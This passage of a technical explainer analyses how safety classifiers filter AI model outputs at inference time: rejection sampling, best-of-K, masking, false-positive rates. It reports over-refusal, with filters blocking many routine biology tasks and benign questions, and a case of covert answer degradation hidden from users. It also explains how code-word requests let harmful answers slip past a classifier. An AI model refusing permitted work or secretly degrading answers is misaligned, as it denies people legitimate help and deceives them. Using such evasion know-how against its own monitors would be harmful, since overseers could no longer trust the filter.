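# How Safety Classifiers Change the Outputs of AI Models at Inference Time

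## What is output filtering, and what counts as a distortion?

Output filtering means checking an AI model's answer before or while the user reads it. The model that writes the answer is called the generator. The service also runs a safety classifier, a separate or attached system (often another language model) that scores a request or an answer for harm. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the classifier flags the text and the service does not deliver it as written. Filtering happens at inference time, meaning while the model is in use, and does not change the generator itself.

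Output filtering is meant to reduce the share of harmful answers, but it also affects which harmless answers reach users, how long those answers are, and sometimes which model wrote them.

### Where a classifier can act

If a pharmacology student asks a chatbot how snake venom lowers blood pressure, an input classifier evaluates only the request, before the model generates any text. Blocking the request at this point saves the computation needed to generate an answer, but the classifier has to predict what the answer would have contained.

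An output classifier reads only the answer. It can check the finished text, which makes the user wait, or it can be a streaming classifier, which judges the text as it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a streaming classifier built at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. After every token (a word or a piece of one), it uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The stream stops once that estimate passes a threshold.

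An exchange classifier reads the answer together with its request. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues for this approach on the grounds that some answers look harmful only when read with the request. For example, a text about "food flavorings" seems innocent unless the reader knows that the request set up the phrase as code for chemical reagents.

Services combine input and output filters. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes an experiment in which a filter called Jev estimated the probability that each of 970 prompts was harmful. In one arm, prompts scoring below 0.3 went straight to the generator, and nobody reviewed the answers. Jev blocked prompts scoring 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the generator wrote an answer, which was released only if Jev scored it below 0.5. A prompt could therefore lead to an answer, a block at the input, a block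 at the output, or a refusal from the generator itself.

That last outcome is easy to confuse with a block. Developers also train models to decline some requests, and a user may not be able to tell a trained refusal from a classifier's, though only the classifier's is an effect of filtering. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately on biology tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of routine research tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

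A flag, meanwhile, settles nothing about what the user gets. That depends on the service's next step:

- Refusal: the service sends a stock message in place of the answer.
- Redraw: the service throws the answer away and has the generator write another until one passes, a procedure called rejection sampling, which Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safer Generative Language Models*, called the most common strategy at this stage.
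- Truncation: a streaming classifier stops the answer partway and the user never sees the rest.
- Fallback: the service hands the request to a less capable model, as happens, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, when a request in virology or toxicology moves a user from Claude Opus 5.5 to Opus 5.
- Hidden degradation: the service still answers, but deliberately makes the answer worse and does not tell the user.

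Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that covertly degraded responses to requests about building frontier AI models. The company estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected loudly, and a day later Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

### Early filters

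Early dialogue systems screened their own candidate answers. Google's chatbot Meena, described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), wrote 20 candidates for each turn and picked the most likely one. In its full version, a classifier layer removed candidates that looked sensitive or toxic. Later that year, in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) at Facebook called a separate classifier the "classic" method. Theirs checked the user's messages as well as the bot's, and after a flag the bot either gave a canned reply or changed the subject. They warned that flagging too many safe utterances makes the conversation worse. Teams in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition, ran into this problem. *Viola* (2021) reports that a stock classifier counted "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart" as offensive, and *CASPR* (2021) describes filtering work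 that went mostly into loosening a blacklist. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) at Google used a single model to write the candidates and score them, dropped those with too low a safety score, and ranked the rest for quality. Meta's deployed BlenderBot still had a separate safety classifier, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), even though its developers were by then training the model to give safe replies. By 2025 the main target had moved from rude chatbots to jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the public summary of the work by Sharma and colleagues, reports that separate input and output classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks on Claude from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage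 points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. A later version ran on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What the filter works on

A language model does not store one answer per question. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system draws one token, appends it, and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole answer:

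p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

where x is the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the answer y. The model is, in this sense, a probability distribution over answers.

Meena's developers published ten sampled answers to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" One was "It's pretty and soothing." According to another, Meena studied marine biology in Hawaii, and according to a third, it grew up in the desert. If a classifier had rejected the answer about marine biology, plenty of others would have been available.

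How much a model's answers vary depends on its decoding settings. With beam search, which looks for the most probable answers, seven of Meena's ten answers were minor variations on not liking the ocean but loving it, and the other three asked why the user didn't like the ocean. At the extreme, greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so the same request normally gets the same answer. The Jev experiment used greedy decoding, so a redraw would have produced the flagged text again.

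A few quantities describe what a filter does to such a distribution. The harmful share, h, is the probability that the generator's answer to a given prompt is harmful before any filtering. The miss rate, m, is the share of harmful outputs that the classifier lets through. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Together they give the acceptance rate, Z, the probability that one draw passes. A draw can pass by being harmful and missed, or by being harmless and rightly left alone, so

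Z = hm + (1 − h)(1 − f).

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the same error rates for a classifier that reads requests. The miss rate is Pr(pass | harmful), and the benign pass rate is Pr(pass | harmless), which equals 1 − f. Both can be estimated by running the classifier on a labelled set and measuring the fractions of harmful and harmless items that pass.

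Raising the threshold makes the classifier flag fewer outputs, so the false-positive rate f falls or stays the same, while the miss rate m rises or stays the same. A classifier that never flags anything has an f of 0% and an m of 100%, so a value for f means little without the corresponding m.

### Why half the blocks can be mistakes

The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that a filter lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it blocks. These rates alone aren't enough to calculate how many of the filter's blocks are mistakes, because that also depends on how much of the material was harmful to begin with.

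Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, 10 of them harmful, and a classifier blocks 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. It blocks 9 harmful answers and about 10 of the 990 harmless ones, so slightly more than half of the answers it blocks are harmless.

The general formula for the mistaken share of blocks is f(1 − h) / [f(1 − h) + (1 − m)h]. With the same classifier and a different harmful share, the result swings a long way:

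| Harmful answers per 1,000 | Harmful answers stopped | Harmless answers stopped | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 9 | about 10 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.9 | about 10 | 92% |

A consumer service where most people ask about recipes and homework is probably nearer the bottom row than the top.

The classifier can still be useful despite these errors. It lets 99% of harmless answers through, and in the middle row it cuts the harmful share of what users receive from 1% to about 0.1%. A provider who quotes the 99% figure and a user who complains that most blocked answers are harmless may both be describing the same system accurately.

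A false-positive rate of 1% is already low, but deployed classifiers often have to stay below it, according to *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), which gives 10% as an example of an unacceptable rate. At 10%, the filter in the middle row would block 99 harmless answers along with the 9 harmful ones.

### Three distributions

The same 1,000 answers show what a distortion is. The unfiltered model delivers 990 harmless answers and 10 harmful ones. An ideal filter would remove only the 10 harmful answers, leaving the proportions among different kinds of harmless answers unchanged. The real filter delivers about 980 harmless answers and 1 harmful one.

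The intended effect of filtering is the difference between the unfiltered model's outputs and the outputs an ideal filter would leave. Distortion is the difference between the ideal filter's outputs and the real filter's. In the example, the distortion consists of one harmful answer that the real filter let through and ten harmless answers that it removed.

Classifiers do not err at random, so their mistakes can change the mix of harmless answers that remain. If the ten wrongly blocked answers were chosen at random, each kind of harmless answer would shrink by about 1% and the mix would stay much the same, so the loss would be hard to notice. But suppose that 20 of the 990 harmless answers discuss toxins and that all ten mistakes fall among them. The classifier would then remove half of the harmless answers about toxins, even though its overall false-positive rate would still be about 1%.

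Something similar seems to happen in biology. Wintermute's team gave 16 combinations of model and agent software two sets of tasks: routine analyses adapted from published research, and invented tasks with a hazard concealed in the attached data. Most combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more of one set also tended to refuse more of the other (correlation 0.91). The team inferred from this that the filters react more to surface wording, such as "pathogen", than to the underlying biology. This explanation rests on a correlation, but it fits the fact that most refusals came from provider filters, which acted before the model could inspect the data.

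The distortion also depends on what replaces a blocked answer. A refusal gives the user a stock message that the generator might never have written. A fallback gives the user an answer drawn from a different model's distribution. With redraws, the answer still comes from the generator, but the probabilities change. Each answer's new probability is its original probability times its chance of passing, divided by Z, the overall chance that an answer passes.

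### Who decides what is harmful

The ideal filter must separate harmful answers from harmless ones, but for many requests people disagree about which answers are harmful. Even for offensive chat, researchers have had to decide by vote. In the LaMDA work, a response counted as safe if at least two of three crowdworkers found no violation. Xu and colleagues asked annotators to guess what fraction of the population would consider a message unsafe.

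Dual-use requests, where the same answer can serve a good or a bad purpose, are harder because reading them more carefully does not resolve them. The student's question about snake venom is a mild case. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of venom that make blood pressure crash, and that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

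Cybersecurity has the same problem. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) notes that a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities may come from its defender or from someone starting a break-in. Asking for the purpose does not help much, since an attacker can state any purpose. Three frontier models refused one request but complied with another that asked for identical actions under a different preamble. The paper proposes grading requests by their content: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how bad that attack would be, how much skill it takes, how far the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. This seems better than guessing at intent, but the paper acknowledges that the cut-off still depends on each organisation's tolerance for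 risk.

OpenAI took a related approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), training models on the safety of the output instead of the user's presumed intent, and penalizing more severe violations more heavily. A model trained this way can give a partial answer to a borderline request, leaving out anything a person could act on. A filter with a single threshold can only pass or block the text it receives.

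Wintermute and colleagues write that a biosecurity refusal test has "no single correct answer", and they do not claim that their routine tasks are perfectly safe. Refusal rates on those tasks ranged from 7% to 74%. How much of the 74% counts as distortion depends on whether the product is an open consumer assistant or a platform for verified biologists.

A false-positive rate depends on which requests the classifier is meant to block. Anthropic means to block dual-use biology on Fable 5, and it also blocks a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. By Anthropic's definition, a blocked request in the margin is a false positive that the company has chosen to accept, while blocking a virologist's dual-use question is correct. The virologist would count both as false positives and calculate a much higher rate for the same classifier on the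 same traffic.

In a clearer case, a journalist reported in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a downgrade in the week of Fable 5's launch.

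## How does rejection sampling change the distribution of outputs?

Rejection sampling means redrawing until an answer passes the classifier. It removes the flagged answers without changing the relative proportions of the rest, and few other ways of keeping harmful text from users do this. But it can take many draws, especially when answers are long, and the shortcuts that save computation distort the output in ways that plain rejection sampling does not.

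### The filtered distribution

For a given request, let p(y) be the probability that the generator writes the answer y. Let c(y) be 1 if the classifier accepts y and 0 if it flags y. The probability that a single draw produces y and the classifier accepts it is p(y)c(y). The sum of p(y)c(y) over all possible answers is the acceptance rate Z.

The user can receive y on the first draw, with probability p(y)c(y). The user can also receive it on the second draw if the first one failed, which has probability 1 − Z, or on the third if two failed, and so on. The total is

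p(y)c(y) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(y)c(y) / Z,

because the series in brackets sums to 1/Z. Flagged answers now have probability zero, and every accepted answer has become more likely by the same factor, 1/Z.

Rejection sampling multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the ratio between any two accepted answers stays the same. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is 100 times likelier to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than that they were first cultivated in Africa. If both sentences pass the filter, the ratio is still 100 to 1 afterwards. This doesn't hold for answers that the classifier flags by mistake, because they are rejected.

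Two standard measures describe how far the distribution has moved. The total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any set of answers. Here it equals 1 − Z, because filtering reduces the probability of the flagged answers from 1 − Z to zero and changes no other set's probability by more. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which each answer has become more likely, taken over the answers users receive after filtering. That factor is always 1/Z, so the KL divergence is ln(1/Z) nats.

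The mean number of draws is also 1/Z, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. If a service allows only five draws, the probability that all five are rejected is (1 − Z)⁵.

| | Z = 0.9 | Z = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| KL divergence | 0.105 nats | 2.30 nats |
| Mean number of draws | 1.11 | 10 |
| Requests with no answer after five draws | 0.001% | 59% |

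These distances measure all of the change, both wanted and unwanted. If 90% of the generator's answers to a request are harmful, a perfect classifier produces a Z of 0.1, and none of the change is distortion.

Kim and colleagues also prove that no other distribution that always satisfies the filter is closer to the original distribution, p. If q is any such distribution and g is the filtered one, then KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖g) − ln Z, where Z is the probability that an output drawn from p passes the filter. KL(q‖g) is never negative and is zero only when q = g. This makes g a natural standard for judging methods that need less computation.

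The number of draws that rejection sampling needs depends on how strict the filter is. When Kim and colleagues required a small model, Gemma-2B, to include the word "amazing" in a 30-token text, only one draw in 435 passed. When they required a happy ending to a story with an unhappy beginning, one in 200 passed. A safety filter passes a much larger share of outputs on everyday requests, but the share would be similarly small for a request that nearly always leads the model to produce text the filter flags.

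Kim and colleagues trained a second generator to imitate the filtered distribution and then filtered its output, which raised the acceptance rates to 42% and 31% with little distortion. Asking the model to use the word "amazing" also raised acceptance, but the resulting texts resembled one another more and tended to use the word near the beginning, so prompting a model to satisfy a filter doesn't produce the same distribution as filtering. Training can't replace the filter entirely either, because ordinary fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero. They also prove that, unless P = NP, in some cases no efficient model that writes token by token can reproduce the filtered distribution.

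### Returning the best of K

A service that caps the number of draws needs a rule for what to send when they all fail. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) sampled up to four continuations of a text and stopped at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none qualified, they returned the one with the lowest score, so an output could still score 0.01 or higher. On toxic prompts, the chance that a different classifier judged at least one of 25 outputs toxic fell from 87% to 31%.

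Best-of-K drops the threshold altogether. The system always draws K answers and returns the one that a scoring function rates best. Its cost is fixed, and it never comes back empty-handed. The KL divergence from the original generator is at most

ln K − (K − 1)/K,

which comes to 0.64 nats for K = 4 and 1.40 for K = 10. Researchers had often used this expression as the exact value until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However large K becomes, best-of-K can do no more than return the better output every time, which is a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula meanwhile grows without limit. It is nearly exact when each possible answer is so improbable that the K draws are unlikely to include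 duplicates, as is usually the case with long answers.

Best-of-K differs from a threshold mainly by changing the relative probabilities of acceptable answers. If each answer is rare, best-of-K multiplies its probability by about K × u^(K − 1), where u is the share of the generator's answers that score lower. With K = 4, the top-scoring answers become four times as likely, an answer in the middle of the ranking half as likely, and one that outscores only a quarter of the others a sixteenth as likely. All of these answers may be harmless. An answer about painkillers that avoids figures probably scores as safer than one that states the maximum dose, so best-of-K with a safety score would favour the vaguer answer.

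If 1% of the answers to a request are harmful, a perfect threshold filter removes them and shifts the distribution by 0.01 nats. Best-of-4 shifts it by up to 0.64 nats because it also selects among the harmless answers. If 90% are harmful, all four draws are harmful 66% of the time, and best-of-4 then returns a harmful answer, whereas the threshold filter would return nothing.

The comparison reverses when the divergence is measured in the opposite direction, from the original distribution to the new one. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of K − 1 − ln K for best-of-K, or 1.6 nats for K = 4. For a strict threshold, the divergence is infinite because the threshold rules out some answers that the generator could write, whereas best-of-K only makes low-scoring answers rare.

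LaMDA's combination of a safety threshold with a quality ranking at least avoids rewarding an answer for being safer than it needs to be.

### Why long answers fail more often

If each token of an answer independently has a 0.1% chance of triggering rejection, an answer of n tokens is accepted with probability 0.999ⁿ.

| Length in tokens | Share that survives | Mean draws for one accepted answer |
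|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 149 |

If the generator finishes every draft before the check, then in the last row's case it writes about 740,000 tokens to deliver 5,000. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to explain why rejection sampling becomes impractical when errors can occur anywhere in a text.

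When the generator chooses the length itself, the filter also makes delivered answers shorter on average. Suppose the generator writes a 200-token summary half the time and a 2,000-token explanation the other half. If about 82% of the summaries and 14% of the explanations pass, 86% of delivered answers are summaries, and the average length drops from 1,100 tokens to about 455. Accepted answers still keep their relative odds, because any particular explanation that passes is as likely as before relative to any particular summary that passes, but far fewer explanations pass.

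The calculation assumes that every token carries the same, independent risk of being flagged, which is a simplification. A classifier that scores a finished essay need not be more likely to flag a long essay on gardening than a short one. The calculation fits better when a filter responds to individual words or passages, because a longer text has more places for a false alarm.

### Small per token, large per answer

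Researchers often judge a change to a language model by its loss per token, which is the average negative log probability the model gives to the tokens of some reference text. Welbl and colleagues showed that this measure can miss almost any effect of a filter.

They considered a filter that accepts flagged text with a tiny probability ε instead of never, which also prevents an endless loop of redraws. The filtered probability of a document is p(y)c(y)/Z. Since c(y) is at least ε and Z is at most 1, this is at least ε × p(y). Taking logarithms and dividing by the document's length n shows that the loss per token rises by at most

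−(ln ε)/n.

If ε is one in 100 million and a document has 1,000 tokens, the loss can rise by at most 0.018 nats per token, which is less than 1% of the 2.40 loss of the model in the study. The rise is this small because the penalty applies once per document and is averaged over every token. The filter may still have made that document nearly 100 million times less likely to appear.

At Z = 0.1, the KL divergence is 2.3 nats per answer, or only 0.0023 nats per token for 1,000-token answers, even though the filter removes nine out of ten answers.

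The bound holds for any classifier, however biased. Welbl and colleagues imagine one that flags every text mentioning actresses. It would pass a test based on loss per token almost as easily as a good filter would. A small rise in loss on texts about some group is therefore not evidence that the classifier is fair, though a large rise is evidence of bias. Finding out what the classifier has removed requires counting whole answers.

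### Masking one token at a time

Throwing away a 5,000-token draft because of one token seems wasteful, so many systems instead check the candidates for each token before choosing one. They set the probability of each forbidden token to zero, scale up the rest to sum to one, and sample from those. Developers use this technique, called masking or constrained decoding, mainly to make models write valid code and database queries, and much of the research on its side effects comes from that work.

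Masking usually produces a permitted answer in one pass, but with the wrong probabilities. Suppose an answer consists of a first token, which is equally likely to be a or b, followed by a continuation. The rules forbid 98% of the continuations after a, weighted by probability, and none of those after b.

Under rejection sampling, the probability that a draw begins with *a* and passes the classifier is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. The probability that it begins with *b* and passes is 0.5. The total probability of passing, Z, is therefore 0.51, so about 2% of the delivered answers (0.01/0.51) begin with *a*.

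Masking allows both first tokens, because each has at least one permitted continuation, and the system picks *a* half the time. The mask then removes 98% of the probability of what could follow *a* and rescales the remaining 2% to 100%. As a result, *a* begins 50% of the delivered answers, about 25 times its share under rejection sampling. Rejection sampling moves the distribution 0.67 nats from that of the unfiltered generator, and masking moves it 1.96 nats.

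*AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general formula. Masking divides an answer's original probability by the product, over all steps, of the total original probability of the tokens that the mask allows. In the example, this product is 0.02 for a permitted answer that begins with a and 1 for one that begins with b, so masking favours the first kind by a factor of 50 relative to their original probabilities.

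*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that exact sampling would weight every candidate token by the probability that the generator will then complete the answer acceptably. That probability is 2% after *a* and 100% after *b*. Computing it for a real language model is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible continuation.

Kim and colleagues give a more natural example, a ban on the word "malaria". Many sentences that begin "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" would fail such a filter, so rejection sampling makes that beginning rarer. Masking leaves the beginning as common as before but forces the sentence to end without the banned word. A safety filter that uses masking could likewise let an answer begin with a promise of instructions and then force it to continue with something else.

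Engineers can approach the correct distribution by making rejection sampling faster or masking more accurate. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) stays exact but records every beginning that has led to a failure and removes its probability from later draws, so the acceptance rate rises. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) correct masking instead. For each grammar, they drew 1,000 unconstrained outputs and trained a small model to predict, from the parser's state and the next token, whether the output would be valid. Multiplying the masked probabilities by this prediction cut the KL divergence from the correct distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of masking's, on average, while taking at most 1.25 times as long. In a pilot test, the adaptive rejection sampler took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long to return its first valid output.

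The correction depends on a parser, which tracks which endings the grammar still permits. Nothing comparable exists for harm.

### Backing up partway

The method of Melcer and colleagues, Approximately Aligned Decoding, is a compromise between starting again and masking. After the text breaks a rule, rejection sampling goes back to the first token and masking deletes only the last one. Approximately Aligned Decoding goes back a variable distance:

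1. The generator writes until the text breaks a rule.
2. The system subtracts the failed text's probability from the distribution and recalculates how likely each of its tokens would now be.
3. Starting from the first token, it keeps each one with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old, or always if the likelihood has not fallen.
4. At the first token that it does not keep, it draws a replacement from the tokens that have become more likely, and the generator carries on from there.

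Approximately Aligned Decoding usually keeps most of a text that breaks a rule. Suppose an answer is two tokens, each A or B, with all four answers equally likely and AA forbidden. AB should then have a probability of one third. Masking raises it to one half, because all of AA's probability goes to AB. When Approximately Aligned Decoding draws AA, it keeps the first A two thirds of the time and otherwise changes it to B, so AB ends up with about 42%. Some error remains because the method re-examines only texts that have broken a rule.

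The team compared the compromise with masking and with ASAp, an exact method that restarts from the beginning after each failure but never repeats a failed text. In a simulation with 27 equally likely three-token sequences, they forbade eight of the nine that began with A. The KL divergence from the correct distribution was 0.38 nats for masking, 0.15 for the compromise and about 0.001 for ASAp. The compromise saved almost no computation, running the model 1.21 times per delivered token against 1.23 for ASAp. It saved more when acceptable sequences were scarce. With 23 of the 27 forbidden, it ran the model 2.14 times per delivered token, against 3.64 for ASAp.

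Two larger experiments support the same conclusion. In one, Mistral-7B-Instruct carried out five writing tasks, such as describing elephants, while avoiding one vowel. Each method produced 25 texts, and AI researchers rated their quality from 1 to 5. In the other, the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model wrote programs while a detector blocked references to nonexistent functions. The programming figures cover only the one-fifth of tasks on which the filter changed at least one output.

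| Method | Writing quality | Model runs per token, writing | Programs that passed | Model runs per token, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.00 | 21.4% | 1.00 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 1.00 | 22.1% | 1.01 |
| Approximately Aligned Decoding | 4.52 | 4.20 | 25.9% | 1.08 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 321 | 26.1% | 1.56 |

The distortion is visible in the masked texts. When asked for a history of artificial intelligence without the letter "a", the model wrote of "investiging computionl modeles" because it had begun words that it could not finish without an "a". ASAp had written only "History of Intelligence" when it used up its budget of 2,000 model runs, which explains its low score. On the programs, where errors were rare, ASAp's extra computation was tolerable and its results were the best by a small margin.

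The writing test was small, and neither experiment involved a safety classifier. The method also assumes that later text can never repair a violation, which is true of a banned letter but less true of harm, since an apparent threat may turn out to be a quotation in a news report.

### Filtering tokens by predicted safety

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rule about each token with a prediction about the finished answer. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations, estimates the probability that the answer will be safe if the generator adds a candidate token and continues as usual. The system accepts the token if this estimate reaches a threshold v and otherwise tries another. In the main experiments, it tried up to 40 candidates and, if all of them failed, used the one with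 the highest estimate.

This does not reproduce the whole-answer distribution either. In the example with a and b, the true probabilities of a safe ending are 2% and 100%. Any threshold between those values eliminates a, which should begin 2% of answers. A threshold below 2% lets a through, and if the next token decides whether the answer is safe, a begins 50% of answers, as it does with masking.

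The method does, however, come with a limit on unnecessary interventions, meaning changes to answers that would have been safe anyway. If the predictions are exact and a share h of the generator's answers to a request is harmful, the proportion of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

[v/(1 − v)] × [h/(1 − h)].

When h is 10%, a threshold of 0.5 affects at most 11% of safe answers, and a threshold of 0.1 affects at most about 1%. For a mix of requests, the second factor becomes an average.

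The proof treats the predicted odds of harm like a gambler's money in a fair game. Among answers that end safely, the expected next value of these odds equals their current value. Because the odds can't go below zero, they have at most a one-in-nine chance of ever growing ninefold. With h at 10%, the odds of harm start at 1 to 9 and must reach 1 to 1, a ninefold increase, before the predicted safety falls below 0.5.

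Real predictions are inexact, so the researchers calibrate the threshold v. They record the lowest prediction for each answer in a separate set of safe answers, then choose v so that at most a chosen share, α, of these lowest predictions fall below it. On new requests of the same kind, the filter should then disturb at most that share of safe answers on average. In their tests, the measured rate stayed close to α.

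Results on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, show what different values of α buy. Without the filter, 84% of answers were harmless.

| Permitted share of disturbed safe answers (α) | Answers left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83% | 50% | 69 |
| 45% | 44% | 94% | 45% | 62 |
| 85% | 13% | 96% | 42% | 45 |

At the strictest limit on unnecessary interventions, the filter protected safe answers but produced no measurable gain in safety. The same was true on BeaverTails, another dataset, where 86% of answers were harmless without the filter and 86.5% with it. Safety clearly improved only at settings that allow the filter to alter almost half of all safe answers or more. A limit on unnecessary interventions is useful, but in these experiments a tight limit also allowed few necessary ones.

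The competing methods, which shift probability towards tokens with safer predictions, changed every answer. Value-filtered decoding stayed closer to the original model on all three datasets. Its balance of safety and helpfulness was comparable or better on two of them and no better on the third, PKU-SafeRLHF. Even when Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the probe's estimates, value-filtered decoding produced more harmless answers than controlled decoding, one of the competing methods, in 14 of 15 comparisons.

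The grading warrants some caution because the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, provided the safety labels used to train the probe and graded the final answers, though its ratings matched the researchers' on 91% of a sample of 280. It also counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful, so part of the drop in helpfulness comes from the filter removing harmful answers.

Some published examples show the filter working as intended. When asked how to open all the fire hydrants in town, the unfiltered model gave steps, while the filtered one changed course mid-sentence and advised against it. In another example, at the 5% setting, the unfiltered model discouraged a user who wanted to make drug paraphernalia. The filtered model began with the same few words but then gave an overview of how to build it.

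## How do classifier errors combine with resampling?

Under rejection sampling, each new draw gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. This hardly matters for most requests, but when a request usually leads to harmful answers, repeated draws can turn a small miss rate into a large chance that a harmful answer reaches the user.

### Refusing after a flag, or redrawing

Suppose a service refuses as soon as the classifier flags an answer. The user then receives a harmful answer only if the generator writes one (probability h) and the classifier misses it (probability m). The chance of delivered harm is

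hm.

If the service redraws instead, a harmful answer can also get through on a later draw. Since redrawing multiplies the probability of every answer that passes by 1/Z, the chance becomes

hm/Z = hm / [hm + (1 − h)(1 − f)].

Suppose 90% of a generator's answers to a request are harmful, and the classifier misses 5% of harmful answers and flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 users who send this request, 45 get a harmful answer on the first draw, 99 get a harmless one, and 856 have their answer flagged. If the service refuses those 856 users, 4.5% of all users receive a harmful answer. If it redraws until an answer passes, the 856 get harmful and harmless answers in the same 45-to-99 ratio, and 31% of all users receive a harmful one.

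| Harmful share of the generator's answers (h) | Harm delivered if a flag ends the request | Harm delivered if the service redraws | Mean number of draws when redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.050% | 0.051% | 1.02 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 4.5% | 31% | 6.9 |
| 99% | 5.0% | 83% | 17 |

Every row uses the same classifier. The harmful share of delivered answers is the same under both policies (31% when h is 90%), but far fewer answers are delivered when the policy is to refuse.

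If the number of draws is capped, the chance of delivering a harmful output falls between the values for a single draw and for unlimited resampling. With at most K draws, the chance is (hm/Z) × [1 − (1 − Z)^K]. For h = 90%, that is 8.4% with a cap of two draws and 17% with a cap of five.

For ordinary requests, redrawing adds almost no risk. When h is 1%, refusing at the first flag turns away 1.9% of users, and about half of those flags are mistakes. Redrawing gives all of these users an answer and raises the chance of delivering a harmful one by about one in 100,000.

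So a service should redraw when h is low and refuse when it is high. It doesn't know h, but each flag is evidence that h is high. Suppose 99% of requests are ordinary, with an h of 1%, and the other 1% are dangerous, with an h of 90%. A request is then 31% likely to be dangerous after one flag and 95% likely after two in a row. Redrawing after the first flag and refusing after the second would work well in this example, turning away fewer than one in 2,000 ordinary requests. An input classifier's score could supply similar evidence before the first draw.

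This calculation assumes that, for a given request, flags on successive draws are independent. That is doubtful when a toxicology student asks a question whose harmless answers all contain the words that set off the classifier. Two flags would then be weak evidence that the request was harmful, and a second draw wouldn't help the student much.

### Errors repeat

The miss rate m is an average, so very different classifiers can have the same m. For example, a classifier might miss 5% of harmful answers overall across many requests with an h of 90%. It could miss 5% on each request, or it could catch every harmful answer on 95% of the requests and none on the other 5%, where the harmful answers use code words it doesn't recognise.

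With the code words, redrawing gives harmful outputs to only 4.5% of users, about the same as refusing, because the requests that fool the classifier do so on the first draw. The figure is 31% when m is the same for every request, which is the highest it can be for these values of h and f and this average m, because hm/Z rises more and more slowly as m grows.

Checking each answer twice with the same classifier may not reduce misses. If the misses all come from code words, the second check catches none of them. It would cut the miss rate from 5% to 0.25% if the errors were independent.

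A harmful answer gets through a filter when the classifier scores it as safe. If a provider rescores delivered answers with the same classifier and threshold to estimate how many are harmful, it will therefore count none, however many there are.

### Picking the answer that the classifier likes best

Best-of-K can make this worse because it selects answers with extreme scores. Suppose 1% of the generator's answers to some request are harmful but written so blandly that the classifier scores them as the safest. Best-of-K returns one of them whenever the K draws include one, which happens 1% of the time with one draw, 9.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. The average safety score of the delivered answers still improves as K grows. A threshold filter with redraws would deliver these harmful answers at a rate of 1%/Z, which stays close to 1% if most answers pass.

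Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how bad this can get for any imperfect scoring function. They measure the function's error, ε, as the root-mean-square gap between its scores and the true quality of the generator's answers. Drawing more answers helps at first because a good one is more likely to be among them. But their bound on the loss from best-of-K also has a term that grows like

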